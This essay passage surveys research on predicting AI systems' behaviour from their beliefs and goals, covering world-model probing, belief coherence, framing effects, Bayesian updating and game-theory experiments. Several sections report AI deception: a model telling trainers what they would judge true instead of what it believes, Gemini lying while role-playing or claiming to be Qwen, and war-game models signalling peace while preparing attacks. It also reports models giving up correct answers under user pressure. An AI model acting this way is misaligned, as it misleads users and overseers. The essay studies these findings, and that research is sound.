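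Nobody has a comparable list of types of machine. An LLM trained on medical textbooks may share much of a doctor's background, whereas a network trained only on patient records shares very little. But engineers know how they trained a machine, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for predicting agents' preferences from their training history. The agents learned to pursue one object, or two different objects in succession, and then had to choose between two objects in an unfamiliar environment. The researchers compared the method's predictions with the agents' choices. A method like this could narrow the candidates for a machine as shared background does for a person, though these agents are much simpler than a medical AI.

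### Probing, asking and testing

An observer can set an agent tasks designed to reveal its world model, rather than waiting to see what it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this works for agents that are good at a wide range of multi-step goals. Each task offers a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve.

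Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *World Models in Pieces*. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the delivery robot expects a sticky door to open when pushed. She gives it nine pushes and lets it choose between aiming for exactly six openings and exactly seven, then between exactly seven and exactly eight, and so on. A robot that expects the door to open 72 per cent of the time will prefer seven to six, and also seven to eight. Its preference switches at seven, so she estimates the probability at (7 + 0.5)/(9 + 1), or 75 per cent. More pushes would give a finer estimate.

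In the version by Richens and colleagues, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.2, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of P. In a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method estimated the probabilities with a low average error, although the agents failed completely at some goals.

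The theorem is mainly about recovering how the world really works, but the same procedure recovers the agent's own model of the world if the agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs. An observer needs that model to predict what the agent will do. The procedure reveals nothing about an agent that plans only one step ahead, because such an agent can choose perfectly without a world model.

Probing would show how the robot sees the sticky door, but it might not help with the medical AI. The proof covers only situations that the agent can observe completely, and the medical AI can't observe which of the five kinds of patient it is treating. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can achieve its goals perfectly without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. The observer needs to know which one causes the other to predict the medical AI's choice when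 the second drug fixes a patient's blood pressure.

Lu and colleagues argue that no realistic agent is good at everything, so an observer should check its world model piece by piece. A program that shops online may predict exactly what happens when it submits an order but be quite wrong about parts of the website it never uses. If it does well on the test goals for a step, its beliefs about that step must be close to the truth. For all other steps, any world model reconstructed from its behaviour will be noticeably wrong. Observers also need the true probability for comparison, which they may not know in a new situation.

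Asking the medical AI what it would do for a patient on the second drug may not help the observer, because an AI may not do what it says. Bellot and colleagues therefore leave such answers out of their calculations. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that developers can't be certain that training will remove this problem. For example, an AI might answer questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and get a reward when its trainers judge an answer correct. It might learn to report what it believes, or to say whatever the trainers would judge to be true. Both policies produce the same answers as long as the trainers are always right. They can give different answers when someone asks whether the sun was shining, because the trainers can't check that.

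According to Friedl and colleagues, feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. This does not rule out training that usually works, or methods that look inside the AI to see which world model it uses. But an observer who relies on the AI's answer about the second drug has to assume that it will be as truthful there as it was in training, so she is again predicting its behaviour in a new situation.

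A simpler option, which the hospital wouldn't have with a doctor, is to run a copy of the AI on invented patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. If the invented records resemble real ones closely enough, people can observe how the AI behaves in the unfamiliar situation before it arises, without working out its world model. The hospital would still have to think of testing that drug, and it would need another test for each further change it could foresee.

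## Different reasoning: are machines coherent enough to be predicted by their beliefs?

Suppose a doctor asks an LLM how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, and it answers 40 per cent. In a new conversation, she gives it the same patient's details and asks whether to test him, explaining that the clinic tests everyone whose chance is at least one in three. Anyone who takes the intentional stance would expect it to say yes. They don't need to know how the model arrived at 40 per cent, just as nobody needs to know Claude's unusual method of addition to predict that it will add 36 and 59 correctly. But the model does have to be coherent, so that its second answer fits the belief it expressed in the first. If the two answers are unrelated, an observer can't use one to predict the other, even if each looks sensible by itself.

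### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine LLMs for this kind of coherence, using 500 cases from each of three domains. The first was kidney disease, where a model read the profile of a patient from a US health survey, including details such as age, weight and smoking. The second was Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the werewolves among them before the werewolves eliminate them. The model read what one innocent player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two conditions in a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

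The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, with answers given as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient, and 12 of them also specified how sure the model should be before saying yes.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number for each case, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. It runs from 0 to 1, and the probability that the model states should fall somewhere near it. For a yes-or-no question, they assume that

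logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, and β is always positive, so a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) is −α/β, and this level of belief is its threshold for the question. A larger β means its answers switch more sharply at the threshold.

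Suppose the threshold is one in three and β is 3. The formula then gives an 89 per cent chance of a yes if z is 50 per cent, and an 11 per cent chance if z is 20 per cent. If β were 1, the chances would be 67 and 33 per cent, and an observer who knew the model's belief would predict its decisions much less accurately.

The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, a program inferred z from some of the model's answers and used z to predict the rest. One version used the three answers about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and another used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

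The predictions were scored by concordance, which is how often the program correctly ranked two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the program accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models were much less coherent, and predictability broadly rose with general capability.

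Concordance is a fairly forgiving measure, because a program can rank patients perfectly and still be wrong about the model's decision threshold. But the formula is also very restrictive. The predictions didn't noticeably improve when Smolin and Wilder gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one degree of belief, or let the curves take more complicated shapes.

The idea of belief doesn't help an observer much if they still need hundreds of examples of every kind of question. The researchers therefore had the program predict answers to a kind of question it had never seen, then in a domain it had never seen, and then both at once. For the most capable models, the program still ranked the decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, its predictions became much less accurate without examples from the same setting.

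The doctor can't ask 16 questions about every patient, but one may be enough. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured by how far the predictions beat chance. If the program ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly using the full set of answers, it would rank at least 86 per cent correctly using the stated probability alone.

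None of this shows that one stored belief produces all 16 answers. Two competent doctors who had never met would also give consistent answers, because both would worry more about an elderly diabetic than about a healthy thirty-year-old. An LLM may likewise work out the risk afresh each time. Whether it does matters to researchers who hope to find the belief inside the network, but not to someone who only wants to predict its next answer.

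### Three ways to set the same threshold

The 12 decisions with instructions let Smolin and Wilder check whether a model would make the same choice when the wording changed but the problem didn't. Some questions told the model to say yes if the probability was at least 33.3 per cent. Others offered a bet that would win two points if the patient was ill and lose one if he wasn't. Others again said that missing a case of the disease would cost twice as much as testing a healthy patient. An agent that maximises its expected points, or minimises its expected costs, should treat all three alike:

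| Chance of disease | Test at 33.3% or above | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A miss costs twice a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Test | Accept: 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 | Test: expected cost 0.6, against 0.8 for not testing |
| 25% | Don't test | Decline: 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 | Don't test: expected cost 0.75, against 0.5 for not testing |

If the LLM gives a probability of 40 per cent and recommends the test but declines the equivalent bet, the framing has affected its choice. Weaker models tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision, and their thresholds could be far from those in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail for this, came closest to following the instructions and showed little framing effect.

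A model with framing effects can still be predictable. If it accepts this bet only when the chance of winning is at least 50 per cent, an observer who knows this will correctly predict that it declines at 40 per cent. The threshold might even be reasonable, since people who dislike risk also set such thresholds. Smolin and Wilder therefore think that weaker models can also have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities. But the observer has to learn a separate threshold for every framing, and Dennett warned that someone who needs many such rules is eventually just describing the machine's design.

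Other studies found that models follow instructions less faithfully when told how bad a mistake would be. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which LLMs tended to revert to their own preferences instead of the user's. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models can often state accurately how unsure they are, but they act as if mistakes hardly matter, even when the penalties are severe. If a wrong answer loses ten points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only when it is at least 91 per cent sure. An observer who knew how confident these models were and expected such caution would have predicted their decisions wrongly.

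### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Models often bet against their own beliefs, which is evidence of incoherence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events, then had them bet on those events at a prediction market's odds. Even the most consistent model chose the side favoured by its own confidence in at most 79 per cent of its bets, and some strong models chose the opposite side more often than not.

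The models weren't betting at random, because they mostly backed the same side when the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings. Part of the problem may have been confusion about prices. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent chance when the market gives it 80 should bet against it, because it is overpriced, but a naive bettor backs whichever outcome is more likely. Most of the models had passed a warm-up test with a fair coin, but that test couldn't reveal this mistake, since both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. If this explanation is right, the models had usable beliefs but bet badly on them, and an observer who noticed the mistake could allow for it.

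It wouldn't explain the rest of what Pal and colleagues found. In a trivia quiz, models could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally used it more when they were less confident, but for some models, confidence made almost no difference. When a user told them they were wrong, models sometimes gave up answers they were confident about and defended answers they were unsure of. The models whose confidence best matched their accuracy weren't reliably more consistent in their actions, either.

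These models were older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also differ in strictness. A model whose confidence threshold for acting is always too high can rank every case correctly and score well on concordance, but Pal and colleagues would count many of its bets as inconsistent.

Wilder had already worked on a stricter test of stated probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models made medical decisions using information that their stated probabilities left out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the figure summed up everything relevant that the model had noticed, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed group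 have the disease and only 20 per cent of the others do, the model used information in its decisions that its stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four models with four sets of patients, and all 16 combinations failed. The failures were often small. Knowing the decision of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, as well as its stated probability would have reduced the error in predicting which patients were ill by about 5 per cent on average. For Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, the reduction was about 15 per cent. The models' decisions also generally moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations. Stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what these models will do.

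Someone relying on a model's stated probabilities can also miss a large change in its behaviour. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), LLM agents received fabricated evidence about things they couldn't know. With the fullest evidence, they committed to acting 48 percentage points more often than with none, but their stated probability moved only about 3 points further from 50 per cent. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) likewise found that a model's move in Regent Chess, a game with hidden information, need not agree with its stated belief.

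### How beliefs change with evidence

An observer also needs to predict how new evidence will change a machine's belief. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease, and a test comes back positive. If the model treats this result as four times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, its estimate should rise to 50 per cent under Bayes' rule. If the estimate rises to 30 or 80 per cent instead, the model still has a belief at each moment, but the observer can't work out the later one from the earlier one.

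In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far LLMs depart from Bayes' rule. They tried several ways of having a model take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while in others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the models' probabilities described the world badly. In such cases, an observer who applies Bayes' rule to a model's stated beliefs will expect the model to be more consistent and less successful than it is.

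LLMs are much more coherent when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had LLMs classify proteins from a series of experimental results. The proteins were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten results. For harder problems, they needed to write and run code. Larger models also seem to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier research in which they violated rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

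Even a model that breaks the laws of probability may be predictable. Yamin and colleagues checked whether each model's estimate for a patient matched the average of its estimates when one more fact, such as whether he smokes, was filled in. If a model gives smokers a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and non-smokers 10 per cent, and thinks a patient is equally likely to be either, it should give him 20 per cent. The models typically missed by much more than a simple statistical program did. But models whose decisions fit their beliefs well didn't necessarily do well on this check, so this kind of inconsistency needn't make decisions hard to predict. People's probability judgements often fail such checks too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

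### The model, the conversation and the role

An observer who learns what an LLM "believes" in one conversation needs to know whether the belief will appear in the next. The belief might belong to the model itself, the trained network that everyone uses, or only to an instance, which is the model together with the text of a particular conversation. Some philosophers suggest that it belongs to a persona, a character that the model can adopt in many conversations.

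Smolin and Wilder compared models with instances by having two LLMs, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times. LLMs pick their words partly by chance, so each attempt went differently. The researchers then had each LLM give a probability five times from each piece of its reasoning. Probabilities based on the same reasoning were more similar, and the reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in a case's probabilities.

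If the probabilities an LLM gives for one patient vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fixing the reasoning would reduce this to about 7, but only someone who has the text of the reasoning or can question the same instance can do this. Answers from one instance also helped to predict the decisions of another that had reasoned separately about the same patient, so much of what an LLM "believes" carries over between conversations. A hospital that tests a copy of its medical AI should still run each invented patient several times, because a single run may not show what the AI will conclude on the ward.

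Filbry and colleagues studied the same question by testing whether a trader could exploit a model's beliefs. Suppose an LLM gives a new film a 30 per cent chance of scoring at least 95 on a review site, but only a 20 per cent chance of scoring at least 90. A trader could sell the model a ticket that pays £1 if the film scores at least 95 for 30p, and buy from it a ticket that pays £1 if the film scores at least 90 for 20p. She would make at least 10p whatever the film scored. The researchers looked for such trades both in probabilities from separate chats and in probabilities given together in a single chat, which is the less demanding test. A model could pass within one chat and fail across several because beliefs belong to instances, or simply because it is easier to be consistent when it can read its earlier answers.

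Role-play makes it harder still to say what an LLM believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that every document was secure, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers followed prompts like this by telling Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

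A prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, had a more lasting effect. It was very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, though telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same result. Smith and colleagues think the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. That is plausible, because a model has to rely on its training and what people tell it to know which model it is. However, they acknowledge that questioning a model is a poor way to find out what it believes if it might be keeping up a lie.

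Actors pose a similar problem, but their audience usually knows they are acting. Someone watching *Macbeth* can predict the actor's next line from Macbeth's beliefs, and what he would do in a fire from the actor's own beliefs. An LLM's user may not know whether a hidden prompt has assigned it a role, or how closely it will keep to that role. The LLMs in Payne's war games were playing national leaders when they signalled peace and prepared to attack. A rival in the game had good reason to treat them as deceivers, but it would be rash to infer that the same models would deceive someone who asked them to check her accounts.

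### Longer tasks and human observers

Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions about events that either happen or don't. An LLM that books a trip or repairs a program makes hundreds of connected decisions, and the early ones change what it faces later. There is some evidence that coherence suffers in such tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a gap between models' beliefs and their actions in multi-step games. The gap appeared both when beliefs were inferred by probing the models' internal states and when the models stated their estimates in words, so faulty probes alone wouldn't explain it. The models also got worse at handling new evidence over long interactions.

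The questions were also unusually easy to interpret. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the instructions supplied the model's goal, so the study is much better evidence about whether LLMs have usable beliefs than about what they want. The Werewolf cases were always from the side of an innocent player, who has less to hide than a werewolf, so we can't assume that one stated probability would be as informative from a model with a reason to mislead. Smolin and Wilder left out every case in which any of a model's 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but none of GPT-5.6 Terra's. If anything, it probably made the weaker model look better, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

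The observer in this study was a statistical program that had typically learned from about 5,000 answers by the same model in the same domain. No doctor has that much practice with one LLM, or could fit curves to its answers in her head. But with the best models, she could simply ask for a probability and compare it with the clinic's threshold. She would still have to trust that figure more than her own opinion of the patient. If she thinks he is obviously healthy, she may expect the model to advise against the test even after it has given a probability of 40 per cent.

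## How well people predict machines in practice

Most people expect a machine to be rational before they have seen it decide anything. Researchers at University College Dublin measured this expectation in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026). They asked 100 people to rate how either a typical person or a typical AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Another 101 people rated reason and feeling separately, so they could say that a decision-maker used both. They still rated the AI almost six points higher for reason than for feeling, and the person nearly two points higher for feeling than for reason. This belief is only a starting point for the intentional stance, which also requires finding out a particular machine's goals and what information it has.

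The Dublin researchers also tested whether this belief affects what people do. They told 630 participants that another player would divide a dollar, and that if they rejected the offer, neither player would get anything. Every participant was offered ten cents. Of those who thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who thought it came from a person. The researchers think people became more calculating because they believed the AI was calculating. But participants answered questions about the other player's reasoning after choosing, so they may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have seen less point in punishing a machine for a low offer. The experiment also didn't test how well people predict an AI, because participants saw the offer before they chose.

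People seem to mentalise about computers when they play against them. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020), Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played against humans and computers. Some opponents of each kind supposedly responded actively, while others followed a script. When players believed their opponent was responding actively, they engaged brain areas associated with mentalising, whether the opponent was a human or a computer. Some of these areas were also more active when the opponent was human. The scans can't show whether the players' predictions were accurate.

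### Guessing what a chatbot will guess

A better test is a game that people can win only by predicting the other players. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used such a game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Each of three players chooses a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize.

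Even if everyone chose 100, the target would be only 67, so it makes no sense to go higher. If nobody goes above 67, the target can't be above 44, and if everyone realises this, it can't be above 30. Repeating this reasoning brings the limit down to zero. Zero is the game's equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chooses it, nobody can do better by changing their own number. With three players, for example, if one switched from zero to 9, the average would be 3 and the target 2, so the two still at zero would win.

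But zero is a good choice only if the others also choose very low numbers. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, and average about 50, should choose around 30. Someone who expects the others to reason this way should go lower still. A player's number therefore gives some idea of how far she expects the others to reason.

In April 2024, 72 students played this game against each other and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while over a third chose a higher one, by about 7 points. The number of students choosing zero rose from 3 to 11.

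Six of the 11 said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, although the game is competitive. According to Barak and Costa-Gomes, the shift came mainly from students with high strategic ability, whom they identified partly by how the students played a two-player version of the game. This finding is less certain than the others because the paper reports 12 students in this group in one place and 17 in another.

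The students always played against people first, so they may simply have understood the game better by the time they met the chatbots. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average fell by only 4 points, which isn't statistically significant, but the rise in zeros was similar.

The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 the question that February, and both chose 50. Claude calculated that the target couldn't be above 67 but still chose the middle of the range. ChatGPT confused the game with a different one.

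Students who misjudged the chatbots could still win, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A student who chose zero would bring the average down to 33 and the target to 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. She could not have learned from winning the £3 whether she had understood the chatbots.

### How language models have played since

Newer models play differently, but "LLMs are rational" still isn't a good prediction of how they play. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 and 2025 play the game 50 times in each of 16 versions, based on earlier experiments with people. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models in this study often lose because they play as if people were more logical than they are.

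The models mostly chose lower numbers than people had, as a good player should, because the target is only two-thirds of the average. A fairer test is how close the models came to that target, which the table shows for four of them in games described as having 18 players. The target is two-thirds of people's average choice in the original experiments, ignoring the small effect of the model's own number.

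| Opponents | People's average | Target | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Only Llama overestimated its opponents every time. GPT-4o was quite close against the first group and underestimated the other two. All four models chose lower numbers against game theorists than against first-year students, which is sensible. The prompt described each model as having the same skills and education as its opponents, so the models' choices may partly reflect role-play.

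Someone who expected zero from "an LLM" would have been nearly right about Llama in two of these games but far off about the other models. Someone who expected 50, based on ChatGPT 3.5, would have been wrong about all the models.

The two-player version is a stricter test of rationality, because the best choice doesn't depend on predicting the opponent. The lower number always wins. If the players choose 30 and 60, for instance, the average is 45 and the target is 30. A player who chooses zero can't lose, yet the five models' average choices against first-year students ranged from 19 to 26. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that none of the models recognised the best strategy. Most people miss it too. In an earlier experiment, only 10 per cent of undergraduates chose zero.

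Other researchers have found both shallower and deeper reasoning. Lu (2025) reports in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* that LLM players took at most about one step of reasoning, fewer than people typically do, though their choices moved towards zero when the game was repeated. This study was already a working paper in 2024, so the age of its models may explain part of the difference. Kader and Lee (2024) found in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that three models trained to reason before answering generally reasoned more deeply than three standard models. OpenAI's o1 took over four steps on average in the usual version of the game. Size also seems to matter. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026) found in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* that larger models were better at playing strategically over several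 rounds.

More reasoning doesn't guarantee more wins, though. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play against records of real people's choices, and the best won 17 per cent of their games. An average player would win 10 per cent of games in a group of ten but 25 per cent in a group of four, so whether 17 per cent is good depends on the number of players. It is easier to compare the models with each other. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, was one of the two best, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol won only 10 per cent.

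### From one success to the next

The same two models answered questions from the International Economics Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 95 per cent right and GPT-4.1 about 78 per cent. Anyone who had seen these scores would probably have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to win the guessing game, which economists study. This is a reasonable way to judge people, because someone who can solve hard equations can usually add up a bill.

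Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, covering 79 tasks, of how seeing what an LLM got right or wrong changed people's expectations of it elsewhere. They call the pattern in these changes the human generalisation function. It was regular enough for a program to predict, so people weren't just guessing, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern.

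Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes were serious. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weak model makes so many obvious errors that people trust it with only 20 easy questions out of 100, and it gets them all right. A stronger model impresses people, so they trust it with 80 questions, and it gets 72 right and 8 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than 6.5, the stronger model scores lower.

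| Cost of a wrong answer | Weak model's score | Strong model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 72 − 8 = 64 |
| 10 points | 20 | 72 − 80 = −8 |

The stronger model answers far more questions correctly, and people are much better off using it when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes do serious harm, people should use it only for questions they are very sure it will answer correctly, but its successes have made them sure about some questions it gets wrong.

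GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but people will also trust them with more, so the problem may remain. The Olympiad scores and the guessing game suggest that recent models can still have one ability without another that goes with it in people. Kader and Lee found a similar gap within a single game. Before playing, all the models they tested explained the rules correctly and chose good numbers when told what the others had chosen. When they played, some hardly reasoned about what the others would choose. Someone who had tested only their grasp of the rules would have expected better play.

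### Errors that look strange

People might predict a machine's mistakes better if they knew to expect one. Some researchers tested this with fooling images, which are patterns that look meaningless to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. In one well-known example, a network labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess how a machine had labelled them. In the simplest version, people chose between the machine's label and another label picked at random, and they usually chose the machine's. Across eight experiments with several kinds of image, people anticipated the machine's answers better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify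 things.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the earlier data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker than first reported and depended heavily on the choice of images and the design of the task. For some ways of making fooling images, they found no agreement. They also objected to counting how many people did better than chance, since a person can do that and still be wrong most of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, for example, someone guessing at random would be right on about one image in 48. Someone who was right on five would be clearly better than chance but still wrong on the other 43.

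How well people predict a machine's label also depends on which wrong answers they are offered. Someone asked whether a machine labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus or a violin can pick the bus by its colours, even if the pattern looks nothing like a bus to her. That is a real prediction, and it might help an engineer who already suspects an error. It is much less useful to a passenger in a self-driving car, who has no list of labels and doesn't know which road sign the car is about to misread.

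### Explanations and practice

Practice helps if people can see how their predictions turn out, as in the curtain experiments. The students who played against ChatGPT and Claude didn't learn the chatbots' numbers until the end, so they couldn't check their predictions as they played.

What people learn by playing against an LLM may also go out of date quickly. In a ten-round version of the guessing game, Kader and Lee told the models the average and the target after each round. By the end, most of the models were guessing close to zero. Someone who had learned how such a model plays its first round would badly mispredict its tenth, and would have to start again when the company replaced the model.

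Explaining a machine's decisions only sometimes helps people predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people became better at predicting a classifier's outputs after seeing explanations of its earlier ones. Most of the explanation methods had no clear effect, but LIME helped when the classifier worked from tables of facts about people. People's ratings of an explanation didn't show whether it had helped them, so user ratings are a poor way to choose one.

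An explanation can make people better at predicting a machine but worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people were given a program that estimated the prices of New York flats. Those who could see a simple formula with only two inputs predicted the program's estimates better than others did. But people who could see their program's formula were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual flat, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

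Both studies used programs far simpler than an LLM. Nobody can show users a two-input formula for how a chatbot works, and chatbots' explanations of themselves are often wrong.

### When to expect rationality

Expecting a machine to be rational works best when the problem is clear and someone has told the machine what to aim for. The delivery robot compares three routes by a rule that its engineers wrote. The most capable LLMs were also fairly coherent when their instructions specified how sure they should be before acting. The expectation is less useful when the right choice depends on what other people will do. In the guessing game, for example, even a perfectly rational player can choose almost any number below 67, depending on whom she thinks she is playing.

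Predicting a model's decisions is also easier if you know how familiar the problem is to it. Kader and Lee changed the target in the guessing game from two-thirds of the average to four-thirds, which moves the equilibrium from zero to 100 but requires much the same reasoning. o1 went from over four steps of reasoning to about one, and the other five models showed none. The researchers suggest that the models' training data mostly contained versions in which the numbers go down. In another game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. People reasoned further than most of the models in this game, including o1, so an observer who had concluded from the usual guessing game that o1 was more rational than people would have predicted wrongly.

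Sometimes a model behaves neither like a rational agent nor like a person. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family of models in a ten-round game for four players. Each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A selfish rational agent would therefore give nothing, certainly in the last round, when giving can no longer encourage others to give. People typically give about half their tokens at first and then less and less.

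The models, whatever their size, kept their contributions level or raised them. They gave more when told that the game might go on indefinitely, but they didn't cut back in the last round even when Teo pointed out that it was the last. Teo's paper is a working draft about fairly small models from 2024, and it cites a study of 25 models in which capable ones did stop cooperating at the end. Still, anyone who expected the Qwen models to act rationally, or to act like humans, would have predicted too little generosity in the final round. A prediction like the caretaker's, that the robot will do tomorrow what it did today, would have been closer.
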